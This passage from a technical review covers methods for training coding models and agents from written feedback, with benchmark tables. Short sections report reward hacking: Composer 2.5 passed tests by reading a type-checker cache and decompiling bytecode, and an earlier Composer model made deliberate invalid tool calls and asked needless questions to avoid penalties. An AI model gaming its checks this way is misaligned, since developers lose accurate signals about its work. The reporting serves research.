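| Without explanations | 51.41 | 79.26 | 55.33 | 77.78 |
| Without the list of lessons | 60.65 | 92.37 | 53.60 | 77.42 |
| Without saved solutions | 60.24 | 80.10 | 52.40 | 78.36 |
| SDPO | 37.66 | 73.55 | 46.20 | 71.27 |

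Every component made a substantial difference on Manufactoria, and explanations mattered most. On the other tasks, removing any one component lowered performance by at most 3.4 points. The components may overlap there, since a lesson and an explanation can describe the same mistake.

In one published example, the policy has to build a machine that accepts tapes containing BRBR. Its first attempt refers to a state that doesn't exist. The second passes 84% of the tests but rejects any tape that begins with another colour, so the policy records a lesson to skip other colours "before or between matches". The third attempt passes 96% and the fourth passes all of them.

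The fourth program is still wrong. After reading B, it skips a G and waits for R, so it accepts BGRBR, which doesn't contain BRBR. Skipping other colours is right before a match begins, but a different colour in the middle of a match should restart the search. The tests missed this, and the half-correct lesson could affect other tasks through the shared list. A false explanation in SDPO or ILF affects only one example, so thorough tests matter more for a method that reuses lessons.

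RESD improved faster than GRPO early in training, even though GRPO made eight attempts per prompt. Each RESD step took longer than an SDPO step, because the policy had to write explanations and lessons, but less time than a GRPO step. Later in training, RESD's accuracy on the easy bouncing tasks fell. Zhang and colleagues suggest using RESD until successes become common and then switching to GRPO.

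### Why the policy's own attempts can teach too little

Another limit of SDPO, which a better explanation does not remove, is that the self-teacher corrects only text the policy has written. *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* (Hao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this limit on mathematics problems. It sorted the problems by how often the untrained model solved them in 128 attempts, then compared training on the policy's own attempts with training on attempts written by the self-teacher, which could see a hint.

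When the model already solved a problem more than 60% of the time, training on its own attempts worked better than training on the self-teacher's. When it had failed all 128 times, training on its own attempts helped very little, even though the self-teacher did much better with the hint. Training on the self-teacher's attempts produced a large improvement on these problems. The same difference appeared on 100 new problems that the untrained model had never solved.

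The summing program shows why this might happen. Suppose the policy usually begins with `lst.sort()`. The self-teacher can raise the probability of an equals sign after `lst`, which would begin the filtering line, but it cannot correct the tokens after the equals sign until the policy writes one. If the policy gives each new token a probability of 0.1, it reaches the second token of the new line in one attempt in 10 and the third in one in 100. Training raises these probabilities gradually, so the policy has to learn the line from left to right.

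Hao and colleagues tested this explanation with invented facts, such as "Sne's coach is Cour", whose answers were 4, 8, 16 or 32 tokens long. When trained on the policy's own attempts, the model learned the shortest answers first and was still behind on the longest after 200 passes through the data. When trained on the self-teacher's attempts, it learned answers of all lengths quickly.

*Disentangling Self-Distillation* (Zuin, Huet and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in 1,200 training runs on tool use, chemistry, spatial reasoning and arithmetic. Some tasks contradicted what the models already knew, for example by using base nine without saying so. On these tasks, training on the self-teacher's attempts added a median of about 8 percentage points over training on the policy's own attempts. On ordinary tasks, the choice made little difference. None of the tasks involved writing programs,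 but an unfamiliar programming language or a company's unusual conventions could create the same kind of conflict.

These results don't contradict SDPO's success on problems the policy had almost never solved. Hübotter and colleagues allowed up to 2,750 attempts at a single problem, which gave the policy time to build a solution piece by piece, whereas Hao and colleagues trained on each problem only five times.

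### Rewriting only the faulty passage

When the policy trains on complete attempts by the self-teacher, it practises continuing from text that it might never write and gets no practice at recovering from its own choices. Localized Context Distillation (LoCD) is a compromise in which Hao and colleagues have the model compare a failed attempt with the feedback, mark the passage where the attempt goes wrong and write a hint for correcting it. The self-teacher keeps everything before that passage and uses the hint to rewrite only the passage. The policy then learns to predict the rewritten passage without the hint.

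In the summing program, the faulty passage begins at `lst.sort()`, and the hint might be that the task involves only positive numbers. The self-teacher starts after the function header and writes the filtering line, so the policy can learn the whole line even if it has never written any of it. The update doesn't use the rest of the program.

For the coding experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 1,793 problems from the contest site Codeforces, rated from 800 to below 1600 in difficulty. The feedback combined test results with the site's official explanations of how to solve each problem. The researchers tested the model on 422 other Codeforces problems and on LiveCodeBench. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded, averaged over three training runs.

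| What the policy learned from | Codeforces 800–1200 | 1200–1600 | Above 1600 | LiveCodeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.47 | 8.20 | 0.55 | 16.71 | 12.98 |
| Rewards derived from critiques (Text2Grad) | 24.02 | 8.03 | 0.37 | 16.72 | 12.28 |
| Its own attempts (OPCD) | 27.20 | 9.88 | 0.70 | 17.06 | 13.71 |
| Its own attempts, from the first error onward (ROSD) | 28.09 | 9.68 | 0.62 | 17.10 | 13.87 |
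| Its own attempts, with shuffled solutions as the extra text (OP²SD) | 25.36 | 8.92 | 0.70 | 16.84 | 12.96 |
| Attempts revised by the self-teacher (TRD) | 28.66 | 10.69 | 0.65 | 18.19 | 14.55 |
| Rewritten passages only (LoCD) | 30.94 | 12.91 | 0.79 | 24.14 | 17.20 |

LoCD did best in every column, but more than half of its lead over the runner-up's average comes from LiveCodeBench. That 6-point lead is several times what variation between training runs would explain. On the hardest Codeforces problems, LoCD gained only a quarter of a point over no training. This is disappointing because the researchers' account suggests that rewritten passages should help most where the policy almost never succeeds. The gain may be small partly because the training set contained no problems that hard.

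In the other rows, the model was tested on new problems, and self-distillation on its own attempts raised its LiveCodeBench score by less than half a point. This is a useful check on SDPO's earlier 20-point gain, but OPCD differs from SDPO in its feedback and other details, so the result doesn't show that SDPO's gain would disappear on new problems.

Hao and colleagues also trained Qwen3-Coder 30B as a software agent on 1,293 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection of real repository issues. The feedback came from the agent's commands, tool results, failed tests and error messages, with no reference patch. The evaluation covered 148 new tasks from repositories in the training set, 117 from three other repositories, and all 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. LoCD resolved a larger share of issues than the other methods compared on both SWE-Gym and SWE-bench Verified. They trained each method only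 once, so this is weaker evidence than the Codeforces comparison.

The researchers tested LoCD's main choices by changing them one at a time. Scores fell when the rewrite started at a random point, and when the self-teacher received the complete record of the attempt instead of a specific hint. Training on everything the self-teacher wrote after the error also did worse than stopping at the end of the passage. All methods trained for the same number of steps, but LoCD uses extra computation to find the error, write a hint and rewrite the passage. The comparison therefore doesn't show that LoCD is the best use of a fixed computing budget.

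### Gains without the right content

Hao and colleagues also ran a version of the shuffled-feedback control. They trained Qwen3-8B on its own attempts at mathematics problems and gave the self-teacher either solutions to other problems or wrong solutions to the same problem. The policy still improved substantially. In some settings, solutions to other problems worked better than correct solutions to the same problem.

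Short instructions with no information about the problem could work better still. Telling the self-teacher to be brief raised the policy's average accuracy by 17.5 points, and telling it to commit to one approach raised it by 16.9, compared with 10.6 for showing it correct solutions. Telling it to question every step added only 1.7. The two successful instructions also reduced the self-teacher's entropy, so much of the improvement may have come from making the policy more decisive, which would not require it to learn anything from the solutions.

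This is a serious problem for claims about learning from feedback, because a higher score after self-distillation does not show that the policy learned the content of the text. SDPO's ablation partly addresses this for code because different kinds of text led to different scores, but it has no shuffled condition. In the Codeforces experiment, training with shuffled solutions left the average score unchanged, while training with matching hints raised it by 0.7 points. That suggests content matters more for code than for these mathematics benchmarks, but the gain is small and the two methods differ in other ways.

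### Who should write the feedback

RESD and LoCD have the policy's own model write the explanation or hint. This avoids running a second model, and the feedback can improve as the policy does. Step-aligned feedback came from a model about 19 times as large as the policy. Kara and Ersoy acknowledge that this method is expensive because the larger model must generate feedback on every new attempt, whereas a reference solution can be reused in many training runs.

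These results do not show which source is better, because the tasks, models, amounts of training and available information differed. The larger model in Kara and Ersoy's experiment saw a reference solution, while RESD's policy saw only its program and the execution output. LoCD's policy wrote its own hints for Codeforces, but it had the official explanations, so it didn't need to discover the solution.

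Zuin and colleagues tested feedback on the policy's response only in a side experiment. In all their main runs, they gave the self-teacher a complete reference answer, and the domains did not include code. A direct test for programming would have the policy and an external model comment on the same failed programs, with the same execution output and no reference solution. It would then train a separate copy of the policy on each set of comments. The test should also include shuffled comments from each source.

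### Estimating the gain before training

Training a policy with every possible kind of feedback would take a lot of compute. *A Predictive Law for On-Policy Self-Distillation From World Feedback* (He, Sieber and Saponati, 2026) instead proposes measuring, before training, how many more problems the self-teacher solves with the feedback than the policy solves without it. This gap closely predicted how much the policy improved over 50 training steps on LiveCodeBench.

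The researchers compared six contexts, including no extra text, general programming advice, execution output, and passing programs with and without execution output. For Qwen3-8B, the fitted line is

$$\text{gain} = 1.492 \times \text{gap} - 0.3$$

with both quantities in percentage points. Suppose the policy solves 28% of problems, and a new kind of feedback raises the self-teacher's score to 38%. The gap is 10 points, so the predicted gain is 14.9 − 0.3 = 14.6 points, and the policy should reach about 42.6% without the feedback. It can finish ahead of the original self-teacher because the self-teacher also improves as its weights follow the policy's.

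The line accounted for about 95% of the variation in the gains (R² = 0.949), with a typical error of 1.6 points. Four sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, fell close to a nearly identical line when the researchers kept the context the same.

The slope varies by model. For Olmo-3 7B it was 0.663, so the same 10-point gap would predict a gain of only 7 points. That line also rests on very little data. Its correlation of 0.998 has a reported p-value of 0.043, which is about what three points would give, whereas six points would give a p-value below 0.0001. Any two points lie exactly on a line, so three points barely test whether the relationship is linear.

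Six points are not many for Qwen3-8B either. He and colleagues report a test that leaves out one context at a time and predicts its result from the others. For both models, the R² values from this test match the ordinary ones to three decimal places, which would be unlikely if the test really predicted unseen contexts. The researchers omitted some contexts that they had not run often enough. They also omitted inconclusive results for a 14-billion-parameter model, so the line may not hold for larger models.

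SDPO's ablation used the same model and benchmark, so it provides a rough outside check. The table applies the Qwen3-8B line to the self-teacher's initial scores, using 27.9% as the policy's starting point.

| Text given to the self-teacher | Initial gap | Predicted gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution output | 4.6 | 6.6 | 12.0 |
| A passing program | 14.5 | 21.3 | 14.7 |
| Both | 14.6 | 21.5 | 20.4 |
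| Both, plus the failed attempt | 11.4 | 16.7 | 16.6 |

Two predictions are close and two miss by 5 to 7 points. The experiments differed in training length and possibly in how they sampled programs, which could explain some of the error. But no straight line could fit both the second and third rows well, because their initial gaps are almost equal and their gains differ by 5.7 points.

Hao and colleagues' results suggest that the prediction is likely to fail on problems the untrained model had never solved. On these problems, the self-teacher had a large advantage, but training on the policy's own attempts transferred little of it. Averaging over a benchmark that mixes easy and hard problems can hide this. Measuring the gap separately for problems with no initial successes would show how much of the predicted gain depends on them.

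Measuring the initial gap requires no training, so it is still useful for choosing which kinds of feedback to try first. It is less reliable for ruling any out. In the SDPO ablation, adding execution output to passing programs raised the self-teacher's initial score by only 0.1 points, but a developer who rejected it for that reason would have missed the best result in the table.

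## Feedback for agents that work on whole repositories

Most of the programs in these experiments fit on one screen. To fix a bug in a real codebase, a coding agent has to search files, run commands, edit code and run tests, and a single attempt can include hundreds of tool calls. Tests can still show whether the final patch works, but they don't show which calls helped.

### One result for hundreds of steps

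GRPO gives every token of an attempt the same advantage, so it can reward mistakes and penalize valid tool calls. Suppose an agent makes four attempts at a task and three pass. In one attempt, it makes 300 tool calls, including one to a tool that doesn't exist. If that attempt passes, its advantage is +0.25, and training makes the mistaken call more probable. If it fails, its advantage is −0.75, and training penalizes the 299 valid calls along with the mistake.

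These errors should average out over many attempts, but slowly. If the mistaken call lowers the chance of success from 50% to 49%, the difference would reach two standard errors only after about 20,000 attempts with the mistake and 20,000 without it.

Feedback can speed this up if it identifies the step that went wrong. This is easy when an agent calls a missing tool, because the call produces an immediate error message. It is much harder when the agent misunderstands the problem at step 40 and the tests fail at step 200. The harder case may also be more common. *Steer, Don't Solve* (Gandhi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that attributes about 65% of coding agents' failures to flawed reasoning rather than wrong actions.

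### A hint at the faulty turn

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, a post from May 2026, describes a commercial coding model that learned partly from written feedback on individual steps. The company makes a code editor with a built-in agent, and it started from Kimi K2.5, an open model. Its example is a call to a missing tool:

1. During a long attempt, the model calls a tool that isn't available. It receives the error "Tool not found" and carries on with valid calls.
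2. The training system returns to that turn and inserts a short hint into the context, a reminder followed by a list of the available tools.
3. The same model, now with the hint, acts as the teacher. It gives a lower probability to the missing tool and a higher one to a valid replacement.
4. The update moves the model's probabilities without the hint toward the teacher's, for that turn only.

This is self-distillation applied to one turn. Cursor gives no formula, but its description corresponds roughly to

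$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}(\theta) + \mu \sum_{t \,\in\, \text{faulty turn}} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid c_t, h)\big)$$

where the first term is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss for the whole attempt, c_t is the context before token t, h is the hint and μ sets the weight of the correction. Suppose the model gives the missing tool a probability of 0.6 and a valid one 0.2, and the hint changes these to 0.05 and 0.7. (These numbers are invented.) The log-ratios are ln(0.05/0.6) = −2.48 and ln(0.7/0.2) = +1.25, so the correction is strong, and it doesn't depend on whether the attempt passed. The other 299 calls still learn only from the final reward.

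Limiting the update to one turn also keeps the hint from affecting unrelated text. Localized Context Distillation sets a similar limit, but its self-teacher rewrites the faulty passage, whereas Composer's teacher appears to only rescore what the model wrote.

It is unclear how much the hints improved Composer 2.5. Cursor reports no ablation of the hints, and it changed several other things at the same time. For example, it used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for the previous version. It also doesn't disclose who or what writes the hints, how the system finds faulty turns or how many turns it corrects. A call to a missing tool is an easy case, because the error message shows which turn was faulty and the hint is the same every time.

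Benchmark scores for the finished model don't settle the question either, because they compare whole products. In *SWE-1.7*, a report on a rival model, Pan, Baronio and colleagues (2026) list Composer 2.5 at 25.6% on FrontierCode, their company's own benchmark, compared with 42.3% for SWE-1.7 and 43.0% for GPT-5.5. Cursor has since moved on to larger models. SpaceX completed its purchase of the company in August 2026, as The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor* reported, and Cursor trained Grok 4.7 jointly with SpaceXAI.

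### Passing the tests by other means

In many of Composer 2.5's synthetic tasks, an agent removes a feature from a working codebase, the model has to rebuild it, and the original tests determine the reward. Cursor discloses two cases in which the model bypassed the intended work. In one, it found a leftover cache from a Python type checker, worked out the file format and recovered the signature of a deleted function (its name, inputs and output). In the other, it found compiled Java bytecode and decompiled it to reconstruct a third-party API.

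The company caught both with automated monitoring tools, but it doesn't report how often such cases occurred. A filter based on tests would keep these attempts as training examples.

Feedback could help here, since one can identify the turn at which the model opened the cache. A hint to work from the task description might make that step less likely next time. Cursor doesn't report trying this, and someone would have to notice the workaround first. It is more common to fix the task. Pan and colleagues also modify their training tasks to prevent reward hacking, and Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) describes using earlier versions of the model to make the company's checks harder to exploit.

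### Guidance between attempts

*Agent-RLVR* (Da, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used written feedback to increase the number of successful attempts its model could learn from. The model, Qwen2.5-72B, solved only 9.4% of SWE-bench Verified, so most of its attempts at similar training tasks would also fail.

After each failed attempt by the policy, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote guidance consisting of a plan, an explanation of the error, and the file and location to change. The policy then tried again with the guidance in its prompt. If the new attempt passed the tests, the researchers paired it with an unguided failure on the same task and trained the policy with DPO to prefer the success. At test time, the policy received no guidance.

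The training set had only 817 tasks. The table shows the percentage of SWE-bench Verified problems that the 72B model solved.

| Training | Solved in one attempt |
|---|---|
| None | 9.4 |
| Fine-tuning on successful attempts, with guidance | 16.8 |
| Fine-tuning on successful attempts, without guidance | 20.8 |
| *Agent-RLVR* without guidance | 19.8 |
| *Agent-RLVR* with guidance | 22.4 |
| *Agent-RLVR*, best of 32 patches chosen by a reward model | 27.8 |

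Most of the improvement from 9.4% to 22.4% didn't require guidance. The guided version scored 2.6 points higher than the unguided one, a difference of 13 of the 500 problems, which could be due to chance. With 32 attempts per problem, the gap was larger, at 38.4% against 34.2%. The guided version also had extra training pairs, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of guidance from that of more data.

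Guidance helped surprisingly little during training. It raised the average number of tasks solved only from 138 to 165 out of 817, even though Claude had access to the reference patch and could name the file and function to change, which comes close to leaking the answer. The policy may have been too weak to write the patch even when given its location.

Fine-tuning directly on guided successes, as in ILF, did worse than fine-tuning on unguided ones. Da and colleagues suspect that the model relied too much on the guidance in its training prompts. ILF avoided this by leaving the feedback out of the final training examples.

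*Agent-RLVR* is also a limited test of feedback on long tasks. Its policy follows a fixed procedure of locating the relevant code and then writing a patch, so it makes far fewer choices than an agent with hundreds of tool calls. The policy receives guidance only after an attempt ends.

### Advice during an attempt

Gandhi and colleagues give feedback while the agent is still working. Every 5 or 10 steps, a feedback model reads the task, the agent's recent steps and its own earlier comments, then adds a new comment to the agent's context. The agent's weights never change, so the agent needs the feedback model on every new task.

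Qwen3-32B solved 26.8% of SWE-bench Verified with feedback from Claude Opus 4.6, up from 8.8% without it. The average cost per problem rose from $0.05 to $0.28, which works out to about $0.57 per solved problem without feedback and $1.04 with it. The researchers therefore trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to give feedback at a lower cost.

Each comment has a fixed structure. The feedback model checks for 12 kinds of error, such as repeating a step, misunderstanding the problem or failing to check the work. For each error it detects, it gives evidence and a way to recover. It then states whether the agent is on track and adds one or two sentences of general guidance. After the agent's 100th step, out of 150 allowed, the feedback model's prompt also includes an instruction to recommend submitting any useful changes.

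Training has two stages:

The researchers ran two coding agents on 500 training tasks, had Opus comment every five steps, and fine-tuned the small models to imitate those comments. They kept comments from failed attempts because they thought success depended more on the agent than on the advice. An outside model judged 132 comments and rated 67% of Opus's as both correct and specific, compared with 29% of the small model's. Another 53% of the small model's comments pointed in the right direction but were too vague, and 18% recommended the wrong steps.

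The second stage addressed this vagueness. At each point in an attempt, the small model wrote 10 comments, and Opus picked the best and worst for correctness and clarity. DPO then trained the small model to prefer the best comment to the worst. The researchers did this only with the 4B model because of cost.

Unlike CTRL, neither stage rewards the feedback model when the agent succeeds. Doing so would require running the agent to the end for every comment, which takes far more compute than testing one repaired program. The drawback is that the small model learns to write comments that Opus approves of, whether or not they help the agent.

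The table shows the percentage of SWE-bench Verified problems each agent solved.

| Coding agent | No feedback | Untrained 4B | 4B, first stage | 4B, both stages | 8B, first stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 8.8 | 10.2 | 11.4 | 14.4 | 13.8 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 20.0 | 20.2 | 24.2 | 26.2 | 25.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.0 | 6.8 | 9.8 | 14.8 | 13.0 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash 30B | 21.6 | 29.8 | 35.2 | 35.8 | 37.6 |
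| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.4 | 16.8 | 31.2 | 34.8 | 31.4 |
| o3-mini | 19.0 | 20.4 | 27.6 | 28.2 | 29.4 |

The better of the two trained models raised the six scores by 5.6 to 16.0 points. All six gains are far too large to be due to chance, and both training stages helped every agent. Using the 8B model with Qwen3-Next-80B also cut the cost per problem from $0.08 to $0.03, because the agent finished in fewer steps.

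Some of the improvement came from agents submitting patches more often. GLM-4.7-Flash submitted a patch in 36.0% of its attempts without feedback and in 83.4% with feedback from the 8B model. The share of submitted patches that succeeded fell from 60% to 45%. A fixed reminder to submit before the limit might have produced much of the gain, but the experiment included neither that control nor one with shuffled feedback.

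The other results are harder to explain as the effect of a reminder. o3-mini submitted a patch almost every time with or without feedback, yet its solve rate was 10.4 points higher with the 8B model. Qwen3-32B submitted patches less often with the trained 4B model but solved more problems. GPT-OSS-120B edited at least one of the correct files in 75.8% of attempts with that model, up from 57.4%.

In a task from Django, a Python web framework, the agent tried to add a method to a class with a text-editing command, but inserted another copy each time it ran the command. The feedback model pointed out the repetition and told the agent to edit the file differently, and the agent submitted a correct patch ten steps later. In another Django task, the feedback model commented 13 times, and the agent stopped acting on its largely repetitive advice.

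The gains may not carry over fully to unfamiliar projects. The 500 training tasks were different from those in SWE-bench but came from the same repositories. On 300 problems in languages other than Python, the 8B model raised Qwen3-Next-80B's score from 9.7% to 11.7% and Qwen3-32B's from 1.3% to 3.3%, a gain of six problems each.

All the agents were also weak by the standards of late 2026. None solved more than 22% of SWE-bench Verified unaided, whereas the best score that September was 97%. A small feedback model may be much less useful to an agent that rarely repeats a failed command.

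### Banning concrete actions

Gandhi and colleagues did not let the feedback model write commands or code, propose a technical approach or tell the agent where to look. The coding agent is usually the larger model and better at such details, so a small feedback model that specifies them could replace a good decision with a worse one.

To test the ban, the researchers trained another 8B model on comments that Opus wrote without it. They also compared Opus's own comments with and without the ban. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

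| Feedback model | Agent | General advice only | Concrete actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained 8B | Qwen3-32B | 13.8 | 12.6 |
| Trained 8B | Qwen3-Next-80B | 25.2 | 24.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3-32B | 26.8 | 40.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3-Next-80B | 38.2 | 48.0 |

The small model's results with and without the ban differed by six problems out of 500 for one agent and three for the other. These differences are consistent with the researchers' argument but far too small to establish it. In one of the two sets of training attempts, the unrestricted prompt also produced fewer usable comments (3,135 against 4,532), so the amount of data may have affected the results too.

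Banning Opus from suggesting code clearly lowered the scores, probably because its comments had been leaking answers. In a sample of 50 problems with comments every five steps, the agent copied more than 30% of its final patch from Opus's comments on 23 problems when Opus could suggest code, and on one when it couldn't. The agent solved 32 of the 50 problems when code suggestions were allowed and 22 when they were banned.

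Copying works only when the suggestion is right. In one task, Opus generated feedback that the agent might need to modify existing classes or create a new one. The agent created a new class and wrote 46 lines around it, but the real fix had no such class, and the patch failed.

The ban is therefore a sensible precaution for a small feedback model and a way to measure how well a large one diagnoses problems. Someone who only wants working patches from Opus would do better without it, although they should first check what Opus would cost to do the whole task itself. The trained models also didn't follow the ban completely. One published comment gives the file and line number of "the key issue", which is the kind of detail the prompt forbids.

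### Scoring an attempt without explaining it

Another way to evaluate a long attempt is to predict whether it succeeded. Wang and colleagues trained their 4-billion-parameter scoring model for OpenHands on developers' reactions and on how much of the agent's code was kept. The model scores an attempt in about a second.

They tested it on 148 SWE-bench Verified problems where some of eight attempts had passed and others had failed. The highest-scoring attempt was correct 73.8% of the time, compared with 57.9% for a randomly chosen one. Choosing by score can't change the result when all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, so the gain over the full 500 problems would be about 4.7 points. A version trained without the labels for agent and user behaviour reached only 63.6% on the 148 problems.

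The scores can also save computing time. When the system accepted the first attempt that scored above 0.5, it needed an average of 1.35 attempts and did 17.7 points better than random choice. The researchers report an 83% saving compared with always making eight attempts, but the method uses 35% more computing time than making one.

Using the scores to choose training data worked less well. Qwen3-Coder 30B solved 46.6% of SWE-bench Verified before fine-tuning, 46.2% after fine-tuning on random segments of real conversations, and 47.8% after fine-tuning on the highest-scoring segments. It solved 50.4% after fine-tuning on segments whose code had survived intact.

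In *SWE-CRITIX*, Hu and Chong (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model to write an analysis of an attempt and then judge whether it succeeded. GPT-5.5 compared successful and failed attempts at the same issue and explained why the outcomes differed. Hu and Chong fine-tuned their model on 10,390 of these analyses, then used GRPO on a much larger set, with a reward of +1 if the verdict matched the test results and −1 if it didn't.

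Accuracy rose from 57% to 66% after fine-tuning and to 78% after reinforcement learning. But 66% of the test attempts were successful, so a model that always answered "yes" would match the fine-tuned version. The final version clearly beats that baseline overall, but not on R2E-Gym, one of the three sources of test problems, where it scored 62% and the baseline would have scored 68%. It also missed 36% of all failed attempts, which would be a serious weakness if developers used its verdicts in place of tests.

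*SWE-CRITIX* writes an analysis, as a feedback model would, but its reward depends only on its verdict, as Critique-Coder's does. Hu and Chong haven't yet evaluated the analyses or tested whether they help an agent repair its work.

A score is most useful for choosing between finished attempts. It puts them on a common scale, and researchers can check thousands of scores against real outcomes. *Agent-RLVR* gained more from its reward model (5.4 points) than from written guidance (2.6 points). However, a low score wouldn't have included the instruction the Django agent needed, which was to stop inserting the same method. Text can redirect an agent during an attempt or serve as the hint for a self-teacher, but it is harder to check, and the agent has to be able to use it.

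### What a model learns from developers' reactions

A single score also gives a model more room to raise it in unintended ways. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor turned developers' reactions to an earlier Composer model into rewards. The system could produce an updated model about every five hours. In live comparisons for Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

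The model also exploited two loopholes. At first, the system discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so the model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a negative reward. The company fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Later, the model learned to avoid risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The company fixed this by changing the reward.

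The second loophole shows what a score omits. Asking a question helps only when the request is ambiguous. For the program that sums the three smallest positive numbers, an agent should ask whether repeated numbers count separately if the request leaves this open, but not whether to ignore negative numbers, which the word "positive" already settles. A reward based on edits treats both questions alike, but a written comment at the turn where the agent asked can explain why the question was or wasn't needed.

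### Style, communication and scope

Cursor used its hints for tool errors and also for coding style and communication. It says that existing benchmarks don't capture these last two qualities well, though they matter to users. Tests are also a poor measure of scope, meaning whether an agent changes only what the user asked it to change. An agent might add the missing filter to the summing program, then rename the function everywhere and reformat the file. The program would still pass its tests, but a reviewer would have much more to read.

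The system could address this by inserting a hint, at the turn where the agent begins to reformat the file, to change only what the request requires. The teacher would then give the reformatting a lower probability. Because the correction doesn't need a failed test, this kind of training applies more widely than ILF or CTRL.

Without a test, however, it is hard to tell whether the hint was right. Fixing some bugs requires changing other files, and a model that learns to keep every change small may only partly fix them. A reminder to be brief could likewise lead the model to leave out a warning the user needed. Even a real improvement wouldn't prove that the model had learned each hint's specific lesson, since Hao and colleagues' policy also improved with general instructions.

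Some of these qualities can be measured in other ways. Users complained that SWE-1.7 explored too much on simple tasks. For its successor, Cognition subtracted a penalty from the reward:

$$R = S - \lambda_e C$$

Here S is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails, C is its cost, and λ_e depends on the effort level the user selects. At medium effort, SWE-2 took a median of 18 steps before it began changing code, down from 48 for the older model. The two started from different base models, so the penalty may not explain the whole drop. Still, a formula can reduce wasted steps because a computer can count them, but there is no comparable way to count how confusing an explanation is.

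Wang and colleagues labelled faults such as exceeding the scope of a request and taking risky actions without permission. In benchmark attempts, faults such as incomplete code or too little testing lowered the success rate by 15 to 21 percentage points. The effects were smaller and less consistent when success meant that a team merged the change or kept the code. These decisions are only indirect evidence of quality, because a team may merge badly written code when it is busy or rewrite good code for an unrelated reason.

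The effect of the hints is even harder to assess in Composer 2.5 because the reward included some of the same goals. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that training rewarded brevity and elegance as well as success, so if the model's code became more elegant, the reward could be responsible rather than the hints.

The company could find out by training two copies of a model that differ only in the hints, giving each to a random group of developers, and comparing the share of edits they keep and the number of complaints they send. A third copy trained with hints from the wrong turns would show whether the hints' content mattered. To measure scope, reviewers could count the changes that the request didn't require, without knowing which model made them.

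Even a careful trial would measure only the preferences of the developers who took part. One team may want short functions and few comments, while another wants the opposite. Jackson and colleagues are exploring ways to adapt Composer to particular organizations, which would let each supply its own standard. When a convention varies between projects, putting it in the prompt may be simpler than training it into the weights.
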